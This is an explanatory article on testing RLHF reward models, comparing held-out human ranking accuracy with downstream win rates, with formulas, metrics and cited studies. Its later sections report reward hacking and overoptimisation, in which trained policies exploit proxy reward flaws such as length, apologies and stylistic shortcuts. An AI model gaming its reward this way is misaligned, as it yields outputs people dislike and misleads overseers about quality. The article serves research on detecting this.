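# Evaluating reward models: agreement with held-out human rankings versus downstream win rates

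## Reward models and the two ways of testing them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models in place of human judges when they train a language model to answer well. The qualities they want in an answer are hard to define with rules, but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. However, people cannot look at every answer, since even one fairly small experiment described below involved 128,000. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to those, and use it to score the rest.

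The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text, and some of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

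There are two obvious ways to test a reward model. One is to compare its scores with human rankings kept out of its training data. The other is to train a language model with it and ask people whether they like that model's outputs. The two tests can give different results, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models are language models with a different output layer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the model takes the prompt and response as one sequence. A linear layer then converts the model's final internal state into a single number, instead of the next-token prediction that the original network would produce.

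Annotators can supply the training data by choosing between two responses, rating responses on a scale, or ranking several responses. Choosing between two is the most common method. Different annotators may give quite different ratings to similar responses, and a model fitted to those ratings reproduces the inconsistency, so ratings may be less informative than they seem.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their scores $r$:

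$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives one response 1.2 and another 0.3. The difference is 0.9, and $\sigma(0.9)$ is about 0.71, so the model predicts that 71 people in 100 would pick the first response. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice:

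$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is about 0.34 if the annotator picked the response that scored 1.2, and about 1.24 if the annotator picked the other one. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the two scores. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best reproduce the human choices.

Two features of this set-up matter for testing. First, the formula uses only the difference between scores, so 101.2 and 100.3 would predict the same preference as 1.2 and 0.3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether a response scoring 1.2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.3 on another.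 Second, developers fit the model to pairs of responses but use it to score responses one at a time, so training a policy may depend on the sizes of the scores, even though annotators only ranked the responses.

The Bradley–Terry model is also a convenient assumption rather than an empirical finding about people. It rules out stable cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that real preferences violate both this assumption and the model's assumption that only score differences matter.

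### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is **best-of-N** selection. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. The improvement comes from the extra sampling, which must be repeated for every prompt. For instance, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) drew 16 candidates per prompt when they compared reward models this way in *RewardBench 2*.

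Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The usual algorithm in the earlier work is **PPO**, short for proximal policy optimisation. The policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it once, at the end. A separate network, the value model, predicts what score to expect along the way. Tokens that led to a better result than predicted become more probable, and tokens that led to a worse one become less so. PPO limits the size of each update by clipping: once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1, moving further in that direction earns nothing more. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, the reference model:

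$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the main setting in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, a response ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.12 from its score. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Without it, overoptimisation is more likely, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

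**DPO**, direct preference optimisation, dispenses with the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a loss of the same form as the one above:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

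DPO replaces the reward model's scores with the policy's own probabilities, measured against the reference model's. In its original form, it needs no separate reward model because people label the pairs, but a reward model can label them instead. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, producing the 128,000 responses mentioned earlier. Each reward model in the study then scored all of them. For each prompt, the top-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.

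Best-of-N, DPO and PPO use different properties of a reward model's scores. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest. DPO on pairs ranked by those scores depends only on their order. PPO also depends on the distances between scores, because the size of the reward helps set the size of the update. A reward model could therefore plausibly work well for one procedure and badly for another.

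### Two tests, side by side

To test a reward model against held-out human rankings, testers collect people's comparisons or rankings of responses and keep them out of the training data. The reward model scores the same responses, and its *ranking accuracy* is how often the order of its scores matches the order people gave. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on pairs and 25% when the task is to find the one good response among four. For longer rankings, testers can also use rank correlation, which measures how close the two orderings are.

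The main expense is collecting the human labels, which only has to be done once. Frick and colleagues assembled 16,038 labelled pairs from the votes of 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Testing another reward model on that set means scoring about 32,000 responses, with no further human work. This tests the reward model directly, without a training run in between. However, it measures only the order of the two scores in each pair, so scores of 0.31 and 0.30 count the same as 5 and −5. It also covers only the responses in the test set, which the policy under development may never produce.

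In the downstream test, the tester uses the reward model to train a policy or to choose among its responses by best-of-N sampling, then asks people to compare the resulting responses with those from a baseline. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's response. It means little unless the tester identifies the baseline, which may be an untrained version of the same model, a competitor's system or a human writer. Some testers save money by having another language model judge the responses, but the win rate then no longer directly measures human preference.

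The downstream test requires training a new policy for each reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning step alone when they trained a summariser with 6.7 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues had the resources to put only nine reward models through the full test. They trained a policy for each and collected 12,190 votes over six days, an average of about 190 for each pair of models. With 190 votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the study had to pool votes across opponents to distinguish closely matched models.

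A downstream win rate measures the result developers want, but it depends on the starting model, the prompts and the training algorithm as well as the reward model. Frick and colleagues held those other factors constant and varied the reward model, but they still caution that their results are limited to one base model and to DPO. Because of these other factors, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, class win-rate comparisons as only indirect evaluations of a reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly says that accuracy measures preference learning more directly, but that the goal is an effective policy, which often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

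### From validation accuracy to a public benchmark

Early researchers applying RLHF to language used both tests and saw no conflict between them. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on their choices. They decided how to build the reward model by measuring accuracy on a validation set of comparisons held back from training. Across seven models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. Validation accuracy was the only practical test for this purpose, because the alternative was to train a policy for every combination of model size and data size. On news articles, which the training data did not include, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, while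 the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

The finished summariser was judged by its win rate against human-written reference summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. To gather data faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward model still used the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs from one prompt. (The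 Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, can treat a ranking as a single whole.)

The InstructGPT team also tested reward models on labellers whose rankings were not in the training data. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labellers, against 72.4% on those who had supplied the training data. The small drop is decent evidence that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular workers, though all the workers came from one hiring process. In the downstream test, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85% of the time. Not all of that preference is due to the reward model, because InstructGPT was also trained on answers written by people.

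For some years after this, reward models got much less scrutiny than the policies they helped train. According to Lambert and colleagues, researchers in early 2024 mostly reused validation sets from earlier projects, where disagreement among annotators limited accuracy to about 60–70%. Several newer public preference datasets had no test set.

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024 and call it the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Its core consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, covering chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model earns a point whenever it gives the chosen response the higher score. They tested more than 80 models on it, and the best scored 89.0 overall. RewardBench became the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to Malik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original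 one.

RewardBench also changed what the test measured. Disagreement between annotators limits how high a reward model can score, so the designers favoured pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as working code against code with a bug. People verified the pairs, but many of the labels record which answer is correct rather than which one people liked. A high RewardBench score is therefore related to close agreement with human rankings, but not equivalent to it.

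### Where the views part

Ranking accuracy remains the primary measure of reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that this measure is practical because it requires only preference labels, which annotators can supply, and no access to the true reward. Frick and colleagues argue instead that, since a reward model exists to train a language model, "in principle, only the downstream LLM performance matters". Even on this view, ranking tests are useful if accuracy predicts the win rate well enough to replace the training run. Experiments must establish whether it does, and the answer may differ between best-of-N, DPO and PPO.

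A third view is that a reward model's quality depends on the policy it trains. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its scores barely separate the responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model that works well for one policy may train another extremely slowly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* challenges the usual standard differently, by disputing the assumption that every departure from the true reward does harm.

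Other disagreements concern the rankings themselves. It is unclear whether a full ranking of nine responses is more useful for training or testing a reward model than the same effort spent on separate pairs. When several people rank the same responses differently, a tester must either compute one consensus order or estimate a hidden quality score behind all the orders. Someone also has to decide whose rankings to use, such as those of the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT or those of several thousand visitors to a website. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so when a reward model scores below 100%, it is unclear how much of the shortfall is error.

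## The case for testing against held-out human rankings

A ranking test checks whether a reward model reproduces human judgement, which is what it is built to do. When a downstream test goes badly, the tester can't tell whether the cause is the reward model, the optimiser, the starting model or the training prompts.

### Separating reward errors from optimiser errors

This argument is older than RLHF for chatbots. Reinforcement learning researchers usually judged a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues pointed out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this method produces both false negatives and false positives.

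A false negative occurs when the learned reward matches what people want but the training algorithm fails to optimise it, so the tester sees a bad policy and rejects a good reward function. For a false positive, suppose an agent can reach three states, and its user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the same agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. A ranking test would have caught the error beforehand, because the learned reward puts B and C in the wrong order.

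A reward model for a language model might reliably recognise excellent answers but confuse mediocre answers with harmful ones. It would appear to work with a strong policy, but fail with a weaker policy that rarely writes excellent answers.

In practice, downstream tests can also reject good reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) varied the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model. They found that a penalty of 0.5 could make PPO training collapse, even with reward models that had trained policies successfully at lower penalties. A tester who saw only the collapsed policies would have learned nothing about the reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues are mostly critical of ranking accuracy, but they accept that the final policy can't show whether the reward or the optimisation is at fault.

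Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly. Their measure, the EPIC distance, first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a constant added to every reward. It then correlates what remains over a chosen set of situations and actions. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and at most 1. They proved that a small distance limits the damage from optimising the learned reward $\hat R$ in place of the true reward $R$:

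$$G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

The left-hand side is the *policy regret*, which is the true reward earned by the best policy for $R$ minus the true reward earned by the best policy for $\hat R$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. $K$ is large when either policy spends much of its time in situations that the test data barely cover.

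The bound holds even if the environment changes after the test, whereas watching a trained policy provides evidence only about the environment in which it was watched. However, the constant is large, so the bound is reassuring only when the distance is very small. The bound also requires numerical rewards on both sides, and people supply only rankings, so the guarantee doesn't extend to ranking accuracy. The condition on $K$ does suggest that, in general, coverage limits how good a direct test can be.

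Testing the reward model alone also makes it easier to find out why one design beats another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with the implicit kind that DPO creates, which score a response using the policy's own probabilities. The team trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same data, then measured ranking accuracy on the original test set, on paraphrased and translated versions of its responses, and on mathematics and code. The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but about as well or better when the subject changed. This pattern supports the team's explanation that implicit models rely more on particular words, and it would have been much harder to find from win rates alone.

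In another experiment, the same team trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the same model generated no correct cycles when used as a policy. At least on this task, ranking answers and producing them are separate abilities, so a model's failure to produce correct answers is weak evidence that it ranks them poorly.

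### Cost and repetition

The computation required for downstream testing grows quickly. In a best-of-N experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues compared ten reward models on 2,733 prompts with 1,280 candidate responses each, which required about 35 million samples and scores. Measuring the pairwise accuracy of ten models on the same prompts takes about 55,000 scores and no sampling.

The difference grows as development continues. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *RMB*, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of user request, that judgements of a policy's outputs can be used for only one assessment. When the reward model or the policy changes, someone has to judge the new outputs. Labels on a fixed set of responses can be reused, so it is practical to compare dozens of training recipes or to check a reward model every few hours during training.

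Benchmark labels don't always come from people, though. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 graded the responses, and it agreed with human annotators on about 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs. Because programs or language models had produced most public benchmark labels, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also tested its reward models against human judgements on an internal held-out set. Agreement was 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 75.6% for the 4-billion model and 81.2% for the 8-billion model. Results like these are the best argument for ranking tests because they measure agreement with people rather than with another machine.

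### Measures of agreement

Testers have several ways to turn a comparison of rankings into a number. The most common is **pairwise accuracy**. For a set $S$ of test pairs, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, Razin, Lin and colleagues define it as

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

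where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie earns half a point. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, give ties no credit at all. The choice hardly matters for a reward model whose scores have many decimal places, but it can matter a lot for a judge that gives marks out of ten.

**Best-of-N accuracy** is the share of prompts for which the reward model gives its highest score to the response people ranked first. The order of the remaining responses does not affect the result.

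**Kendall's tau** compares whole rankings. For $N$ responses, it counts the pairs that the model and the people put in the same order, $n_c$, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, $n_d$:

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If there are no ties, it is related to pairwise accuracy by $\tau = 2\,\text{acc} - 1$.

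**Spearman's rho** uses the number of places $d_i$ by which each response's rank differs between the two orderings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Testers should calculate Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho separately for each prompt and then average the results, as Wen, Lou and colleagues do. A reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts, so pooling responses into one ranking would mix real errors with arbitrary differences in score between prompts.

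Suppose people rank four responses A>B>C>D, model 1 ranks them B>A>C>D, and model 2 ranks them A>B>D>C. Each model swaps one adjacent pair, so each orders five of the six pairs correctly and has a Kendall's tau of $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. In both rankings two responses are one place out, so Spearman's rho is $1 - 12/60$, or 0.80. But best-of-N sampling with model 1 would return B instead of A, the response people ranked first, while model 2 would return A.

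| Measure | Model 1: B>A>C>D | Model 2: A>B>D>C |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Top-weighted tau | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The last two measures use the whole ranking but give more weight to the top. **NDCG**, normalised discounted cumulative gain, comes from research on search engines. Each response's gain here is the number of responses that people ranked below it, so A has 3, B has 2, C has 1 and D has 0. The tester divides each gain by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, using the response's position in the model's ranking, and adds the results. The perfect order gives $3 + 2/1.58 + 1/2$, or 4.76. Model 1's order gives 4.39, or 92% of the maximum, and model 2's gives 4.69, or 99%.

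**Top-weighted tau** is Kendall's tau with a weight on each pair. One common weighting adds the reciprocals of the two ranks, so the pair A and B has a weight of $1 + 1/2$, or 1.5, and the pair C and D has a weight of $1/3 + 1/4$, or 0.58. The six weights add up to 6.25. Model 1 swaps A and B, which lowers its score to $(6.25 - 2 \times 1.5)/6.25$, or 0.52. Model 2 swaps C and D, which lowers its score only to 0.81.

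Ties require a further adjustment. **Tau-b** divides by a smaller number when either ranking contains tied pairs:

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0 - t_h)(n_0 - t_m)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the total number of pairs, $t_h$ the number tied in the human ranking and $t_m$ the number tied in the model's scores. If a third model gave A and B the same score and ordered every other pair correctly, it would have five concordant pairs and no discordant ones. Its tau-b would be $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or 0.91.

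The right measure depends on how developers will use the reward model's scores. Best-of-N accuracy is the natural choice for best-of-N sampling, although choosing the second-best response earns no more credit than choosing the worst. If numerical quality scores are available, testers can instead calculate how much the model's choice improves on an average response, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Wen, Lou and colleagues did this with five responses per prompt. Pairwise accuracy suits a reward model that will label pairs for DPO, especially if the pairs come from all parts of the ranking.

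Tau and rho are better suited to training methods that use every response in a group, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how its score compares with the group's average. An error anywhere in the ranking can push the policy the wrong way. Rho penalises large displacements more heavily than tau does. Against the human order A>B>C>D, the rankings C>B>A>D and B>C>D>A both get three pairs wrong and have a tau of 0. Their rhos are 0.2 and −0.2 respectively, because the second ranking moves the best response to the bottom. NDCG and top-weighted tau make sense when developers will keep several of the best responses, for instance as training examples. Tau-b is the appropriate version of tau when annotators may declare ties.

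Switching measures can change which reward model looks better. On the helpfulness questions in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, Skywork's 70-billion-parameter critic, a model that compares responses in words, had a pairwise accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 78.1% for the company's 8-billion-parameter reward model. On the best-of-N questions, which require a model to rank one winner above every loser in a list, the critic led 64.0% to 62.7%. Both gaps are small.

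### A current example: IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well automatic judges rank responses by how closely the responses follow instructions. The benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models, and cost about $15,000 to build. Each instruction contains several constraints, such as a word limit or a required tone. Annotators, or a script where one existed, decided whether each response met each constraint.

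The team then combined these decisions into a *preference graph* for each instruction. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Suppose response A meets the word limit and has the right tone, B meets only the word limit, and C has only the right tone. A beats B and C, but the graph doesn't rank B against C because nobody has established whether length matters more than tone. Two annotators checked every relation, and the team kept the 71.2% that both accepted. The average graph has about seven responses and eleven relations, which cover roughly half of the possible pairs.

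This is a cautious way to build a ranking because it doesn't impose an order where the evidence is ambiguous. All the responses to an instruction come from the same language model, so a judge can't do well just by recognising the better model. However, the labels cover only one aspect of quality. A high score shows that a judge can identify which response followed the instructions, but not that it can identify which one people would enjoy more.

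Wen, Niu and colleagues used tau-b to compare each judge's ranking with the graph. In one version of the test, judges received the list of constraints and marked each as met or not. People who had not helped build the data scored 0.755, and the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.609. In the other version, judges gave an overall assessment without the list. Dedicated reward models can take only this second version, and the best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.133, barely above the zero expected from random ordering. That model had topped the published RewardBench 2 table with 84.1%.

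People had the checklist when they scored 0.755, so that score is not a fair comparison for those reward models. General-purpose language models are a better comparison. Without the checklist, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.456, so the task was clearly possible, and the reward models were bad at it.

The benchmark also revealed one reason for the low scores. In some items, the system prompt, where a developer gives standing instructions, conflicts with the user's request. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges ranked responses that obeyed the user higher. On the subset where such conflicts were frequent, the Skywork model's tau-b was −0.489, meaning that it reversed the human order of more pairs of responses than it matched. A developer could fix this fault with new training data, but a low win rate would not have identified it.

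The low scores mattered less in practice than they might suggest. The team took 300 new instructions, generated eight responses to each and had judges choose the best. The Skywork model's choices met 81.7% of the constraints on average, compared with 85.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The worst of the 15 judges scored 79.6%. Judges that did well on the benchmark tended to choose better responses, and this relationship was stronger than for three older benchmarks. Still, a very large gap in tau-b corresponded to a difference of only a few percentage points in the quality of the chosen responses.

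### What "held out" has to mean

The simplest held-out set is a slice of the training dataset. It is a weak test because its prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and the same language models wrote its responses. For example, *ResponseRank* (2025) used 2,000 held-out comparisons from its training dataset, MultiPref, but classed them as in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training data. Its out-of-distribution data came mainly from RewardBench 2.

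Test data can differ from training data in two ways. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes *prompt shift*, where people ask about different things, from *response shift*, where the prompts are similar but the responses come from a different source. Both are normal in use. Developers apply reward models to subjects that the training data barely covered. When they train a policy, the policy's responses change with each update, so by the end the reward model is scoring text that effectively comes from a new source.

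Response shift may be more serious than prompt shift. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy under each kind of shift and found that it fell under both, but more with new responses than with new prompts. A benchmark that collects new questions but reuses responses from the models that generated the training data would therefore miss much of the drop in accuracy.

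A convincing held-out set needs new pairs, with prompts from a different collection and at least some responses from language models that wrote none of the training data. It is useful to report results for new prompts and new response sources separately, since a single average can hide a failure on either. The tester also has to make sure that the material is new. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), for instance, reports that widely used training data contained prompts matching RewardBench's.

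Even a well-made fixed set contains a tiny fraction of what users will ask. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, try to learn more from each label by choosing the test items after seeing the reward models. They search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the responses on which two reward models disagree most. A trusted judge decides which model is right, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking. Every label then helps to separate the two models, whereas many labels in a fixed set go to pairs that both get right. But because the chosen items are unusually contentious, the results show which reward model is better, not how often either will be right in ordinary use.

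### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of ranking tests acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues, who designed RewardBench 2, say accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. Ma and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. Because of this gap, they check their own benchmark against downstream results.

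Gleave and colleagues similarly concede that although a small EPIC distance puts an upper limit on regret, a large one doesn't prove that regret will be large. In an environment where the agent's actions have no effect, every policy does equally well, so even a terrible reward function causes no regret. Likewise, if all of a policy's responses to a prompt are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the reward model scores highest.

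"Necessary" also needs qualification. The agent with the order A, C, B behaved perfectly as long as it could reach A, even though it ranked the other two states wrongly. So a policy can succeed with a reward model that ranks some pairs wrongly, provided the errors concern responses that don't affect the outcome. But a developer who doesn't yet know which policy, prompts or optimiser the reward model will be used with can't tell which errors are harmless, and so has good reason to want few of them.

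## The case for judging a reward model by the model it trains

Users see only the responses of the policy that a reward model helped to train, never the reward model's scores. Its mistakes on a benchmark don't harm users if those responses are good, and high ranking accuracy doesn't make up for bad responses. This is why Frick and colleagues hold that only downstream performance matters in principle.

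A more practical argument is that a fixed test set can't show what will happen when a policy is trained with the reward model. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's responses differ substantially from the policy's. Training makes this worse because it tends to push the policy towards responses the reward model overrates.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

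*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces overoptimisation to a change in the policy's responses. A reward model's scores are fairly reliable for responses like those in the preference data it was trained on. Policy training then makes high-scoring responses more probable, including those the reward model overrates, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish them from good ones. Eventually the policy produces responses unlike any in the preference data, and the reward model's errors on these may be much larger.

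Suppose one in 1,000 of the initial policy's responses has a quirk that people dislike but the reward model gives an enormous score. In a test set of paired responses from that policy, about 0.2% of pairs would contain the quirk, so it could lower ranking accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But best-of-N sampling would return a quirky response to 1.6% of prompts with 16 candidates, and to 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning could produce the quirk even more often, since each update makes it more common.

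Quirks in real reward models can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### The 2022 experiment

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation would have required a huge number of human labels, so they replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept 10% for validation. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies using best-of-N sampling and PPO.

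They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, which is the average of the log-ratio in the PPO penalty described earlier. For best-of-N sampling it equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

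Each method has its own values of $\alpha$, which sets the initial rise, and $\beta$, which sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Under best-of-N, the gold score follows a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain by $d = \alpha/\beta$. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gradually. The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would miss the decline. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples and then checked it with 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

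Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

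Why does the gold score fall, rather than just level off? Suppose first that the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$. Choosing high proxy scores then partly means choosing lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gold gain of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in a reward model's score has a third of the variance of the gold score, each extra point from the reward model means an average gain of 0.75 of a point in the gold score. Such noise shrinks the gain but never makes it negative, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to features, such as length, that accompany quality in the training data but not outside it. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers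 where people would have preferred short ones.

I think this distinction is the crux of the case for downstream testing.

A ranking test can detect ordinary noise in a reward model because noise lowers accuracy on the held-out set, but it cannot detect reliance on a pattern that holds in the test data and fails only outside it.

The experiment also gives some support to judging reward models by held-out agreement. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons held up equally well under optimisation, whatever combination of model size and training data had produced that loss. However, all the proxies had the same architecture and the same source of labels. The gold model was also closely related to the proxies, so any mistakes it shared with them would not have shown up as overoptimisation.

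### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes and can appear during the first pass through the training data. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found it with process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Policies trained on those scores earned nearly perfect rewards while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the reward increase came from stylistic shortcuts. This comparison avoids the main weakness of the 2022 design because it used correct answers instead of a gold model.

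The biggest revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They first proved a limit for a simplified setting in which the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain is at most

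$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a distance $K$. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and even the best of $2M$ random draws is not very far above average. Once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks doing harm.

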